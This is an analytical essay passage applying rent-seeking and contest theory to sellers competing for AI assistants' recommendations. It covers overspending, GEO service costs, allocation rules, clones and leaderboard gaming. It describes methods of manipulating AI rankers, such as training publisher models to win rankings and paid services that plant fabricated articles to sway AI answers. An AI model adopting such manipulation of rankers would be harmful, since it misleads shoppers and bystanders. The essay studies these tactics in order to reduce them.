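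In games between five publishers, where an equal share of wins would be 20%, a trained version of the Mistral model came first in 60% of rounds and its best untrained rival in 11%. If training cost $1,000 and first place in a round were worth $1, the trained publisher would gain 40 cents a round over an equal share and recover the cost after 2,500 rounds. If all five publishers trained equally good models, they would spend $5,000 in total and each would still win 20% of rounds. When *RLRF* increased the number of trained publishers from one to five, the publishers' documents became more alike and the ranker's scores did not change significantly.

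Training improved the documents to some extent. Human raters gave the trained publisher's first documents an average relevance of 2.73 out of 3, compared with 1.83 for an untrained rival's. By the 30th round, the two were almost equal, at 2.80 and 2.77, because the rival had improved by competing. Readers therefore got better documents sooner, but not much better ones in the end. In another set of games, where all five publishers used the same underlying model, the relevance of the trained publisher's documents fell to 2.23.

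The gain also depended on which ranker the publisher faced. A publisher trained on one ranker won only 27% to 29% of rounds under three others. At that rate, it would need more than 11,000 rounds to recover the $1,000, so using several rankers would weaken the incentive to train. But a publisher trained on another of the rankers won 44% to 58% of rounds under rankers it had not trained on. Using separate evaluators therefore gives little protection if they reward the same things.

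## How large the loss is

Nobody publishes what sellers spend to please AI assistants. Economists who study lobbying have the same problem. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, point out that governments have no incentive to collect data on competition for the privileges they hand out. Some researchers have looked for indirect signs, such as upscale restaurants and golf courses in capital cities, where lobbyists can meet officials. Others have inferred the waste from the value of the privileges.

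### Inferring waste from the prize

The inference multiplies three numbers:

loss from spending = V × D × w

V is the prize, D is the dissipation rate, and w is the share of spending that uses up resources without benefiting anyone. Posner set D to 1 when he estimated the cost of monopoly. For five equal sellers, that is correct if the highest effort always wins. In a Tullock contest between the same sellers, D is 0.8 at r = 1 and 0.4 at r = 0.5. Setting D to 1 when r = 0.5 would overstate spending by a factor of 2.5, even if the prize were known exactly.

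D can also depend on details that an outsider would never see. Suppose five sellers have a language model draft product pages at $1 each, and the best page wins $100. If each seller orders all its drafts at once, this is a Tullock contest with r = 1, and together they spend $80. In *Search Contests* (2026), contestants look at each draft before deciding whether to pay for another. Each seller would then keep ordering drafts until it got one in the top 5%. That takes 20 drafts on average, so together they would spend an average of $100, the full value of the prize. D can be lower in a contest with several rounds. If two rivals play best of three, and equal spending gives them even odds in each round, *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) gives a bound that puts their average combined spending below 75% of the prize.

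Economists disagree about w too. Hillman and Ursprung recount that in 1978 Cowling and Mueller got high estimates for the United States and Britain by treating firms' advertising as rent seeking, and that Littlechild replied with a defence of markets. Anyone who counts all GEO spending as waste treats it the way Cowling and Mueller treated advertising, although some of it pays for product pages that are clearer to shoppers.

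### The Tullock paradox

Tullock assumed full dissipation in 1967, but by 1972 he had concluded that people spend far less on seeking rents than the rents are worth, at least in the United States. Economists call this the *Tullock paradox*. It is a reason not to set D to 1, but how far that reason applies to AI assistants depends on what explains the paradox.

Tullock's favourite explanation was that voters punish open handouts, so politicians disguise them. A government that wants to reward bus drivers might run near-empty buses instead of raising drivers' pay, which leaves drivers a smaller benefit to compete for. AI assistants recommend sellers openly, so this explanation does not apply to them.

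Inequality among contestants does carry over. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, total spending is

(p − 1) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vₚ)

where p is the number of sellers who find it worthwhile to compete and v is what the recommendation is worth to each. This follows from a formula in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026). If the recommendation is worth $100 to one seller and $20 to each of the other four, all five compete but spend only $19 in total. An economist who assumed they were equal would have predicted $80.

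Spending is lower still when the prize benefits a whole group. Suppose an assistant will recommend either electric or stovetop kettles, and each type has 50 makers who would each gain $100. If each side acted as one firm, the two would compete for $5,000 and spend a total of $2,500 at r = 1. But each maker would rather let the others pay. Hillman and Ursprung show that total spending then depends only on what one member of each group would gain, so here it is $50. This result applies to trade associations but not to sellers who each want their own product named.

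Risk aversion is a weaker explanation. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reports that risk-averse people spend less in experiments, as most theory predicts. But Hillman and Ursprung cite a result showing that contestants with a standard form of risk aversion still use up much of the prize.

Dividing the prize explains little by itself, because a seller that cares only about its expected income would spend the same either way. A cautious seller might spend more, because a steady share is less risky. Visible spending can also understate the loss, since budgets may leave out the entry costs that Cornes and Hartley found could account for most of the dissipation.

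### People overspend in the laboratory

People usually overspend in laboratory contests. Sheremeta reviewed 30 experiments on Tullock contests with r = 1 and equal contestants. In 28 of them, participants spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount. The median excess was 72%, and the excess in those 28 ranged from 10% to 256%.

For the five kettle sellers, overspending by 72% would raise total spending from $80 to about $138. Each would spend $27.52 for a one-in-five chance at $100, and would lose $7.52 on average instead of earning $4. A seller that overspent alone might not notice, because if its four rivals kept to $16, spending $27.52 would only reduce its average profit from $4 to $2.55.

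The excess tends to grow with the number of contestants. Sheremeta gives results from Lim and colleagues for three group sizes, which imply these dissipation rates:

| Contestants | Equilibrium dissipation rate | Excess spending | Actual dissipation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 230% | 293% |

Mistakes are one likely cause of overspending. Participants receive an endowment to spend, and someone who picked an amount at random would usually overspend if the endowment was large. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for 120 points, where the equilibrium is 22.5 points each. Participants with 60 points to spend spent 29.3 on average, and those with 40 spent 21.0. The two studies that found no significant overspending both capped spending well below the value of the prize.

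Many people also seem to enjoy winning itself. In another of Sheremeta's experiments, more than 40% of participants spent something to win a prize worth nothing. Some care more about finishing ahead of their rivals than about earning the most. People may overrate small chances, which would raise spending in large groups but lower it between two contestants.

Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, reanalysed the same 30 experiments. They found more overspending when people played only once, and less in countries with greater ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity. An earlier reanalysis found that overspending rises and then falls as the endowment grows. Since all this work uses the same data, it does not independently confirm the 72%.

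Newer experiments on other kinds of contest had mixed results. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), participants' bids over two stages added up to more than the prize about 10% of the time, which should never happen in equilibrium. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026), pairs of players competed for 100 points in a live all-pay auction, where both kept raising their bids and both paid their last bid. The median pair's winning bid averaged 50 points over 30 rounds, and the loser paid less, so together they spent less than the prize. But 14.2% of pairs had an average winning bid above 100 points.

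Firms may be more careful than these participants. People in experiments spend less when they have earned the money first, and they stay closer to the equilibrium when the prize is shared than when one person wins it all. A seller competing for thousands of recommendations in effect receives a share, and it would eventually run out of money if it lost $7.52 on every contest. But a marketing manager, like the participants, is spending someone else's money, and AI answers vary so much that a firm may take a long time to learn that its budget is too high.

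The laboratory results do not contradict the Tullock paradox, because the contestants in these experiments are equal and usually pay nothing to enter. For real sellers, $138 is better treated as a high estimate than as a forecast.

### Do AI contestants overspend?

Sellers may increasingly let AI agents decide how much to spend. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed 15 studies comparing language models with people in strategic games. Teo expects models to play close to the textbook equilibrium in well-known games because their training data contain the solutions. If so, they would not overspend in contests as people do, but Teo found no studies that tested this in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions.

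The closest evidence comes from the *Kelly mechanism*, which divides a resource such as network capacity in proportion to bids and makes everyone pay their bid. If every unit of the resource is worth the same to a bidder, the payoff is that of a Tullock contest with r = 1. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested this game with agents running on Google's Gemini Pro. With two agents and a prize of 2, each agent bids 0.5 in equilibrium, so together they spend half the prize. Agents told to maximize their profit in the current round converged to this equilibrium.

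Yao and colleagues then told the agents that they would all gain by lowering their bids together, and suggested bidding low as a signal. In one run the bids soon fell to 0.1 and 0.2, which cut total spending to 15% of the prize. Since the prompt explained the strategy, this result does not show that agents would find it on their own. In larger groups, cooperation failed when agents could see only the total of all bids. Sellers competing for an AI assistant's recommendation usually cannot see even the total.

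Ferraz and Houf's experiment is more recent than Teo's review and does include AI contestants in an all-pay auction, though they were neural networks trained on people's bids, not language models. The median winning bid was about 9 points lower when a person faced one of these agents instead of another person. Yet both players made a profit in only 5.1% of human-AI pairs, compared with 14.9% of human pairs. Two people sometimes took turns winning with low bids, which the agents seldom did.

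Telling people that they might be facing a machine trained to play optimally lowered the median winning bid by 8.8 points, whether or not they were. A seller could therefore spend less because it believes its rivals use AI, even if they don't.

Language models may be less prone than people to overbidding in other settings too. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) studies second-price auctions, where the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. People bid too much, while most of the models that departed from this strategy bid too little. The main models it tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old. In *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026), people beat language models at dividing 100 campaign trips among nine states, but that game has a fixed budget, so it cannot measure overspending.

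The objective a seller gives its agent may matter more than the choice of model. Tang and colleagues told their seller agents to get selected more often but didn't mention costs. An agent with that objective and access to a bank account would have no reason to stop spending at $16.

### Efficiency bounds leave out the spending

Computer scientists often measure the damage from competition by the *price of anarchy*, which is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium. Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang (2018), in *On the Efficiency of All-Pay Mechanisms*, prove that this ratio is at most about 1.185 for an all-pay auction with one prize, so on average the winner values the prize at least 84% as much as the contestant who values it most. When bidders compete for several items in simultaneous all-pay auctions, the ratio is at most 1.82 under fairly general conditions,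 which guarantees 55% of the best possible welfare. For the Kelly mechanism, the guarantee is 75%.

It would be a mistake to conclude that a contest for one prize wastes at most 16% of it. Christodoulou and colleagues define welfare as the value of the prize to whoever receives it and do not subtract what contestants pay. That makes sense if the payments are a transfer to an auctioneer, but not if sellers spend the money on manipulating a score. For two sellers and a ranker that always picks the highest effort:

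| Value to each seller | Average value to the winner | Average spending | Left after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 and $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| $100 and $50 | $87.50 | $37.50 | $50 |

The equal sellers have a perfect price of anarchy of 1, yet they use up the entire prize.

The bounds also don't measure mis-selection, because they count the value of winning to sellers rather than how much shoppers benefit from the product. A seller of bad kettles with high margins could win every time, and the outcome would still count as fully efficient.

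### What sellers pay for GEO

In *GEO Services Cost*, Moraru (2026) collected advertised prices in October 2026. Tools that track how often a brand appears in AI answers cost from $29 to more than $1,000 a month. Agencies advertise fees of about $1,500 to more than $50,000 a month, and the higher fees usually cover articles and press placements as well as advice. Several of the figures come from companies that sell these services, and Moraru found no authoritative benchmark. Advertised prices do not show how many firms buy the services or what discounts they get.

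Prices in China start much lower. *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？* (古廿, 2026) describes packages costing from 9.9 yuan, less than two dollars, to several thousand yuan. One removal company paid several thousand yuan and spent nearly a month publishing articles, but still did not appear in AI answers. Contest theory assumes that effort improves the chance of winning, but a service that has no effect wastes the buyer's money without hurting the buyer's rivals.

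Estimates of the prize are just as uncertain. The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026) reports a forecast by the software company Salesforce of $75.8 billion in AI-driven sales during Cyber Week, the shopping period around Black Friday. Sellers compete only for the profit that depends on the AI's choice. If that profit is between 2% and 10% of sales, the prize is between $1.5 billion and $7.6 billion. Total spending would then range from $0.3 billion, with the smallest prize and the 19% dissipation rate for one dominant seller, to $10.4 billion, with the largest prize and the 138% rate from the laboratory case.

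The prize is probably growing, whatever its size. AI traffic to retail sites rose 91% in a year, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026).

### An estimate for one market

Suppose five equal kettle sellers compete for 1,000 recommendations a month. Each recommendation is worth $100 in profit, so the total prize is $100,000 a month. Every seller hires an agency and subscribes to a tracking tool.

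| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's asking price, per seller | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| Tool's asking price, per seller | $29 | $1,000 |
| Share of the asking price that sellers pay | 70% | 100% |
| **Total paid by five sellers** | **$5,352** | **$80,000** |
| Share that pays for labour and computing | 60% | 90% |
| Share of that work that benefits nobody | 30% | 90% |
| **Monthly loss from spending** | **$963** | **$64,800** |

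The asking prices fall within the advertised ranges, but the percentages are guesses. The loss from spending is therefore between 1% and 65% of the prize. The last row alone accounts for a threefold difference, so better data on it would narrow the range considerably.

In the high case, the sellers pay exactly what the Tullock formula predicts at r = 1, but this match results from the prize chosen for the example and doesn't support the formula. If each recommendation earned $10, the same budgets would be eight times the prize, and sellers would have to cut their spending or leave.

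Neither case includes the sellers' staff time or the assistant operator's spending on defences, both of which would increase the loss. But the sellers might have spent some of this money on ordinary search optimization if AI assistants did not exist. That part of the loss is real, but AI assistants did not add it.

Mis-selection is a separate loss. If manipulation changes 200 of the 1,000 recommendations, and each of those shoppers gets a kettle worth $5 less, the loss is $1,000 a month. That is slightly more than the loss from spending in the low case and far less than in the high case. Mis-selection can be the main loss where manipulation takes few resources and mistakes do a lot of harm, as in Tang and colleagues' tool market.

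Harm to bystanders is the hardest loss to estimate. 古廿 reports that a GEO provider wrote articles celebrating the tenth anniversary of a logistics company founded in 2024 and credited it with a factory it did not have. Such articles can also mislead customers who find them through an ordinary search. Suppose 100 shoppers a month who never use the assistant read fake reviews and buy a kettle worth $5 less than the one they would otherwise have bought. The harm would be $500 a month.

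## Allocation rules that lower the stakes

An AI assistant scores sellers, then turns the scores into recommendations. Its operator can change the second step without changing the first. If the change makes first place less valuable, sellers have less reason to compete for it.

### Sharing part of the exposure equally

The simplest rule of this kind divides a fraction φ of the recommendations equally among all sellers and lets them compete for the rest. Each seller then competes for (1−φ)V instead of V, so total spending in a Tullock contest is

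(1−φ) × r(n−1)V/n

With five equal sellers, r = 1 and a prize of $100, sharing 30% of the prize equally cuts total spending from $80 to $56. If the highest effort always wins, the same equal share cuts average total spending from $100 to $70. The percentage reduction is larger under the softmax rule with rising costs, because spending there depends on the square of the prize. In the earlier example, with β = 0.2, total spending falls by about half, from $25.60 to $12.54.

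If the five kettles are equally good, shoppers lose nothing. Now suppose that a recommendation is worth $100 to the maker of the best kettle and $50 to each of the other four. At r = 1, seller i's share of the contested recommendations is

1 − S/vᵢ

where vᵢ is what a recommendation is worth to that seller and S is what all five would spend if there were no floor. Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2026), in *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions*, use this formula to study how a buyer can spread work among competing suppliers. Here S is $44.44, so the best kettle gets 55.6% of the contested recommendations.

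The table compares the floor with making the ranker less sensitive, which also softens the contest. Both changes cut spending to $56 when the sellers are equal.

| Rule | Spending, equal sellers | Spending, unequal sellers | Best kettle's share, unequal sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1, no floor | $80 | $44.44 | 55.6% |
| r = 1, 30% shared equally | $56 | $31.11 | 44.9% |
| r = 0.7, no floor | $56 | $34.83 | 38.0% |

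In this example, the floor saves more money when the sellers are unequal and sends more shoppers to the best kettle.

The rule still sends 10.7% of shoppers to a worse kettle, but it saves $13.33 per recommendation. If all the spending is manipulation, the loss outweighs the saving only when the best kettle creates at least $125 more value than another. The seller's extra profit accounts for $50 of this, so the shopper would have to gain at least $75. Few kettles differ by that much, though medical treatments might.

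The break-even figure is the same for every φ, so if sharing 30% is worthwhile, then by this calculation sharing 100% and choosing kettles at random is better still. But at 100%, no seller would gain recommendations by making a better kettle, and anybody with a product page would get an equal share.

Even a 30% floor attracts newcomers. If entry costs $4, five equal sellers enter without the floor and spend the whole $100 on competing and entry. With the floor, nine enter and spend $62.22 on competing and $36 on entry. The total is $98.22, so the extra entry cancels almost all the saving. A floor therefore needs some limit on who can claim a share.

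### Lotteries among qualified contestants

A *partial lottery* sets such a limit by first testing which contestants are good enough and then drawing winners at random from those that pass. Some research funders, including New Zealand's Health Research Council and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, already choose grants this way.

Gross and Bergstrom (2018), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, treat a grant competition as a contest in which most of the effort is wasted, because the funder wants the research rather than the proposals. According to a survey they cite, academics at leading American universities spend 19% of their research time preparing proposals. In their model, stronger proposals take more time, but good ideas are easier to write up than poor ones, so proposals still help the funder pick good projects.

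Suppose reviewers make no mistakes and the funder supports the best 15% of projects. The researcher whose project is just good enough will give up as much research time as the grant is worth. Everyone above that line must write an equally strong proposal, or that researcher's rivals just below the line would overtake them. If 45% qualify for a lottery instead, and a third of those win, the line is lower and crossing it brings only a one-in-three chance of a grant. The paper's illustrative parameters, on a scale where the best possible project is worth 1, give these results:

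| Rule | Average value of a funded project | Research lost to proposals, per grant | Net gain per grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the best 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Draw a third of the best 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The lottery funds worse projects than an ordinary competition but leaves science better off. Gross and Bergstrom prove that the lottery's net gain per grant depends only on how many applicants qualify, not on how many win. So if a funder's budget shrinks and the qualifying line stays the same, the lottery remains as efficient per grant as before, while an ordinary competition eventually becomes less efficient. When an ordinary competition has perfect reviewers and offers one grant to a very large field, preparing the proposals uses up about as much value as the funded project produces.

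Ordinary competitions compare even worse if a grant also brings promotion or prestige, because researchers then work harder on their proposals but the same projects win. The whole programme can end up taking more value from science than it adds. Sellers who advertise being an assistant's top choice have a similar extra reason to spend.

The parameters do not come from data, and Gross and Bergstrom knew of no study that compared the efficiency of real lotteries and competitions. They describe two attempts to save applicants' time without changing the stakes. In 2012, two divisions of the US National Science Foundation replaced two rounds a year with a single two-stage competition, which did not meaningfully reduce the total workload. In 2014, Australia's medical research council halved the length of an application, but researchers spent more time on applications than before. Both cases fit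 the result that contestants in a Tullock contest spend the same total time even when each unit of effort takes less time, because they put in more effort.

Funders that don't want a single lottery can sort proposals into a few tiers, each with a different chance of funding. In the paper's simulations, this puts both the waste and the average quality of funded projects somewhere between the levels under a lottery and under a competition.

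A lottery also has to be public to reduce wasted effort. Applicants who do not realize how much of the outcome depends on chance will put in too much effort. An operator that secretly randomizes its recommendations would make its answers worse without reducing sellers' effort, at least until they noticed.

### When the operator wants the effort

*Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2022) models a school that values applicants' effort as well as their skill. The school has places for a fixed fraction of applicants and chooses how the chance of admission depends on rank. An applicant's score is skill multiplied by a function of effort.

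In equilibrium, all applicants have the same chance of admission that their skill alone would have given them. Applicants in the lowest band of ranks make no effort. Those in each higher band work just hard enough that overtaking them isn't worth the effort for applicants in the band below. The school's rule therefore changes how hard applicants work but not the order of the bands.

In the paper's numerical example, the school has places for 20% of applicants. If it admits the top 20%, applicants' effort uses up 65% of the value of the places. If it gives everyone in the top 40% an even chance, the figure falls to 39%. The average score of those admitted falls by 37%, but their average skill falls by only 11%. Most of the decline in scores comes from applicants working less.

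How much the school loses by using the lottery therefore depends on what applicants were putting their effort into. It loses most of that 37% if they were learning mathematics, and the 11% if they were paying for coaching in exam tricks. An AI assistant's operator faces the same question about the effort that goes into product pages.

Liu and colleagues prove that, among rules with a single cutoff, the school does best without randomness and applicants do best with a pure lottery. Society may prefer a moderate lottery if it values everyone's scores, including those of rejected applicants, because such a lottery can keep more people working.

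Randomness can sometimes help the school too. With three levels of admission chance instead of two, it may get higher scores than by admitting only the top applicants for certain. This can happen when a few applicants are far more skilled than the rest. An ordinary cutoff gives them little reason to work once they are safely above it, but a higher level makes them compete again. An operator that wants less manipulation therefore has a reason not to add a special badge for the very best sellers.

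Lotteries also help contestants who start at a disadvantage. Suppose half the applicants in the same example attend poor schools, which lower their scores by 20% for the same skill and effort. If the top 20% are admitted, these applicants have an 11% chance of admission, against 29% for the others. A lottery with equal odds among the top 40% changes the chances to 17% and 23%. Small sellers with less effective marketing would gain in much the same way.

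### Several prizes instead of one

An assistant could try to reduce competition among sellers by recommending two kettles instead of one. Whether this saves money depends on what the sellers know about one another.

Start with five equal sellers who know they are equal, and an assistant that ranks them strictly by effort. A seller that spends nothing comes last. Since every amount a seller might spend must pay equally well, each seller earns on average exactly what last place pays. Total spending is therefore

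V − n × (prize for last place)

If the top seller gets $60 of the $100 and the second gets $40, total spending still averages $100. Dividing the prize among more winners does not reduce spending unless the last-place seller also gets a share, as happens with an equal-share floor.

This changes when sellers' values are private. Suppose each of the five sellers knows only its own value for the recommendation, which is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. With one winner, the sellers' combined spending averages $66.67. If the top two share the exposure equally, it averages $50. Sharing lowers the average value of the exposure to the sellers that receive it from $83.33 to $75, but raises the sellers' combined profit from $16.67 to $25.

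Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, show that a single prize draws the most effort when each contestant's ability is private and each added unit of effort is no harder than the one before. An operator that wants less effort can split the reward into several prizes. Baranski and Goel (2024), in *The effect of competition in contests*, extend the single-prize result to contests with only a few possible levels of ability, and find that it holds with even a little uncertainty about rivals.

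Moving money between the lower prizes has a less predictable effect. Baranski and Goel show that with two levels of ability and constant unit costs, making these prizes more unequal raises effort if strong contestants are common enough, but lowers it if weak contestants are common enough. The operator would need to know the mix of strong and weak sellers to decide whether to make the prizes more or less unequal.

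Splitting the prize more equally can also backfire by increasing effort. Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) prove in *Turning Up the Heat* that this always happens when contestants are identical and each unit of effort is more burdensome than the last.

For example, if e units of manipulation cost a seller e² dollars, five sellers competing for a single $100 prize produce 16.7 units in total on average. With four prizes of $25 and nothing for last place, they produce 21.9, or 31% more. Together they spend an average of $100 in both cases. A single prize leads sellers to make occasional large efforts, whose last units are very expensive. The smaller prizes lead to steadier efforts, which buy more manipulation for the same money. The sellers are no better off, and shoppers see more manipulation.

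*Effort-Maximizing Contests* similarly concludes that giving nearly everyone a prize draws the most effort when the first unit of effort is almost no burden and each further unit is more burdensome. These conditions fit a seller with a language model fairly well, since the first rewrite takes almost no effort and later gains are harder to find.

However, *Choosing your own luck* points out that the result of Fang and colleagues concerns contests without noise, and that the best division of prizes may lie between the extremes if costs rise over some ranges and fall over others. Manipulation may well have such costs, for instance if a seller must first pay for testing software and can then make many changes cheaply.

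The number of rivals also affects strong and weak contestants differently. *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* examined 755 programming contests with 2,775 randomly assigned contestants. Most performed worse against more rivals, but the most skilled performed better. An assistant that considers fewer kettles at a time might therefore get less effort from the strongest sellers and more from everyone else.

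### Capping what sellers can spend

A cap works well when the sellers are equal. If five sellers would each spend $16 at r = 1 and a rule limits them to $10, total spending falls from $80 to $50 and each still wins a fifth of the time.

A spending cap can raise total spending when sellers are unequal. For example, two sellers might value an AI assistant's recommendation at $100 and $50, and the assistant always picks the higher spender. Without a cap, their combined spending averages $37.50 and the weaker seller wins a quarter of the time. With a cap of $24, the stronger seller can no longer outspend the weaker one, so both spend $24 and the assistant picks at random. Total spending rises to $48, and the weaker seller wins half the time. The cap has to be below $18.75 to reduce total spending.

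An assistant's operator also cannot see sellers' budgets. The operator can limit how much text the assistant reads from each page or how often a seller may update a listing, but sellers can still spend as much as they like on finding the best 300 characters. In Tang and colleagues' tool market, a limit of that kind did not prevent ten sellers from making nearly identical claims.

### Three ways to share citations

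An answer engine that cites several pages needs a rule for dividing attention among them. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such rules in a model where the engine's answer changes as publishers rewrite their pages.

Each page is a point in a space where nearby points have similar meanings. The engine finds the k pages closest to the user's question and averages them. It then blends that average with information already in the model to produce an answer, which is another point in the space. It divides citations according to how close each page is to the answer.

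A publisher's payoff is

share of citations − λ × (distance from its original page)

where λ is the cost of moving away from what the publisher first wanted to say, and distance is measured as a squared difference. The shares add up to 1, so the publishers' combined payoff is 1 minus everything they spend on rewriting. In the terms of contest theory, it is 1 minus the dissipation rate.

The first rule, *argmax*, gives all the citations to the closest page. The *softmax rule* gives each page a share proportional to exp(−β × its distance from the answer). The *linear rule* starts from equal shares and raises or lowers each one in proportion to how much closer or farther the page is than its rivals on average. Its slope can be at most 1/n, because a steeper slope could produce negative shares.

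Dekel and colleagues assume only that a publisher makes a change whenever it finds one that raises its payoff, and ask whether the changes ever stop.

| Rule | Must rewriting settle down? | Publishers' combined payoff in simulations | Relevance for users in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | No, and there may be no stable outcome to reach | Lowest | Usually highest |
| Softmax | No, if β is high | Highest | Usually lower |
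| Linear | Yes, if the answer uses every page | In between | Usually lower |

A small example shows why argmax keeps publishers moving. Suppose there are three publishers and the answer is the average of their pages. If one of them moves to the midpoint between the other two, the new average equals its page, and it gets every citation. Another publisher can then do the same, and this can continue forever. In the paper's version, each move raises the mover's payoff by more than three quarters of the value of all the citations.

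The linear rule prevents such cycles by making the game a *potential game*, in which a single number rises by the same amount as a publisher's payoff whenever that publisher improves it. The number has a maximum, so improvements above any fixed minimum size must eventually run out. But the proof requires the engine to use every competing page. If it uses only the closest few, as most search-based engines do, cycles can occur under the linear rule too.

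The main simulations had five publishers and allowed up to 1,000 rounds of rewriting. When the answer used all five pages, softmax and linear settled in every run, and softmax settled faster. Argmax almost never settled, but it gave users more relevant answers and citations in most settings. The exception was when answers depended entirely on the publishers' pages and not on the model's own knowledge. Argmax's answers were then less relevant than those of the other rules.

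Argmax was the best rule when the designer gave little weight to publishers' costs, softmax when the designer gave them a lot, and linear when the weights were more balanced. Under softmax, raising β made citations more relevant but left publishers worse off, and it had almost no effect on the relevance of answers.

Some of softmax's advantage over the linear rule in these simulations may come from the settings used rather than the shape of the rule. The simulations set β to 1, which keeps each of the five publishers' share of citations between 8% and 40%, so softmax was already close to an equal-share floor. The linear rule used its steepest slope, which rewards a small move towards the answer about 25% more than softmax does when publishers are level.

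The model also penalizes publishers for how far their final page is from their original, not for each rewrite. A publisher that rewrites its page 200 times and returns to the original incurs no penalty. Argmax would look worse if the model counted the cost of every rewrite.

Argmax's benefit to users is also uncertain because the model defines a page closer to the answer as a more relevant source, so publishers' effort partly improves their pages. If publishers could make a page look closer without making it more useful, they would still spend the most under argmax, but users might gain nothing from it. The simulated pages also had only two dimensions, while real systems use hundreds, and the differences in welfare between argmax and the other rules shrank as the researchers added dimensions.

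### Why softer rules attract clones

Every rule that shares exposure more widely gives contestants a reason to enter more than once. In a Tullock contest, a seller that divides its effort equally among k pages multiplies its total weight by

k × (1/k)ʳ = k^(1−r)

If a page's weight is its effort raised to the power r, then at r = 0.7 a seller who splits the same effort among ten pages about doubles their total weight. Lowering r to discourage wasteful effort therefore also rewards sellers for publishing many near-identical pages. Guaranteeing every page an equal minimum share has the same problem.

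Clones can cancel the benefit of the floor. Suppose the floor shares $30 equally among all pages, and sellers can add pages at ten cents each. Each seller's share of the $30 then depends on how many pages it submits. Five sellers would submit 48 pages each, spending $24 in total. They would also spend $56 competing for the other $70, which brings total spending back to $80. The operator could give one share to each seller instead of each page, but it would need to know who owns each page.

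This problem is acute in blockchain networks, because anyone can join under any number of names. Garimidi and colleagues look for ways to buy computing work without giving all of it to the cheapest supplier, since a network with a single supplier is fragile. Two of their three designs give each supplier a share that falls as its price rises. Both designs reward clones, because a supplier that submits the same price under ten names gets ten shares.

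The third design from Garimidi and colleagues is a Tullock contest with r = 1. Suppliers bid for shares of a fixed budget, and each receives work and money in proportion to its bid, with the bid deducted from the money. One large bid earns as much as several small ones with the same total, so they can prove that clones never help.

A larger budget spreads the work more widely in this contest. If the work costs one supplier $1 and each of four others $2, the cheapest supplier gets 56% of it with a budget of $3 and 27% with a budget of $10. The bids come out of the suppliers' payments, so they transfer money to the buyer rather than waste resources. However, a supplier can lose money if its rivals bid more than it expected.

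The proof applies to bids of money, which a supplier must divide among its clones. A seller can copy a finished product page in full with almost no effort, and ten copies have ten times the weight of one at any r. If five sellers have equally good pages and one of them posts its page four times, that seller's share rises from 20% to 50%. A contest with r = 1 is therefore safe from clones only if each copy takes as much effort as the original, or if the assistant recognizes duplicates.

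### Asking developers to rank their own models

Leaderboards that rank AI models by votes face the same problem, since a developer can submit near-identical versions of a model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* proves that, under the usual way of calculating ratings and with enough models and votes, a developer benefits from submitting copies of any model that has a real but uncertain chance of coming first. Luck in the voting gives each copy a slightly different score, so an extra copy gives the developer another chance at first place. The result applies to models that all appear on the public leaderboard, not to private variants that developers test and discard.

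The researchers simulated new votes, using Arena's scores on January 1, 2026 as the models' true quality. A single clone raised some models by about eight places on average in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes. The gains were much smaller for the very best and worst models, and on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes per pair.

The proposed remedy is a rule called *You-Rank-We-Rank*. Each developer ranks its own models, and if a model scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, the leaderboard lowers the lower-ranked model's score.

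For example, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical Cohere models, which scored 1052 and 1069. Under the usual rule, the developer's best score is 1069. Under the new rule, the developer has to say beforehand which copy is better. If it picks the copy that scores 1069, it keeps that score. If it picks the other, both copies get 1052. The two outcomes are equally likely, just as they would be with a single model, so submitting a second copy gives the developer no advantage.

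The leaderboard's operators do not need to identify which models are clones. In the simulations, the average gain from cloning fell to about zero, though some models still rose by up to two places because adding a clone also changes its rivals' ratings. The resulting ranking was also closer to the true one. This held even when developers made mistakes in ranking their own models, until the mistakes became very common.

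Developers may have a reason to rank their models dishonestly. Suppose a developer's closed model is slightly better than its open-weight model, but only the open-weight model can win a leaderboard. If the developer ranks the closed model first, bad luck for that model could also hurt the open-weight one, so the developer might put the open-weight model first. Applying the rule separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, but the rankings may then contradict one another. Another version of the rule ignores the developer's ranking of two models once there are enough votes to separate them clearly.

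The rule has a more serious weakness if developers can submit models one after another. A developer could enter a clone, see its score, and keep entering new clones, ranking each above the last, until one scored well by luck. The rule also depends on knowing which models belong to which developer. That is reasonable to expect for a leaderboard with a few dozen well-known companies, but much harder for an assistant that reads product pages from anyone who can register a website.

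## Scoring, auditing and charging contestants

The operator of an AI assistant can also keep its allocation rule and change what the assistant scores or what sellers have to pay to raise their scores.

### Giving manipulable data less weight

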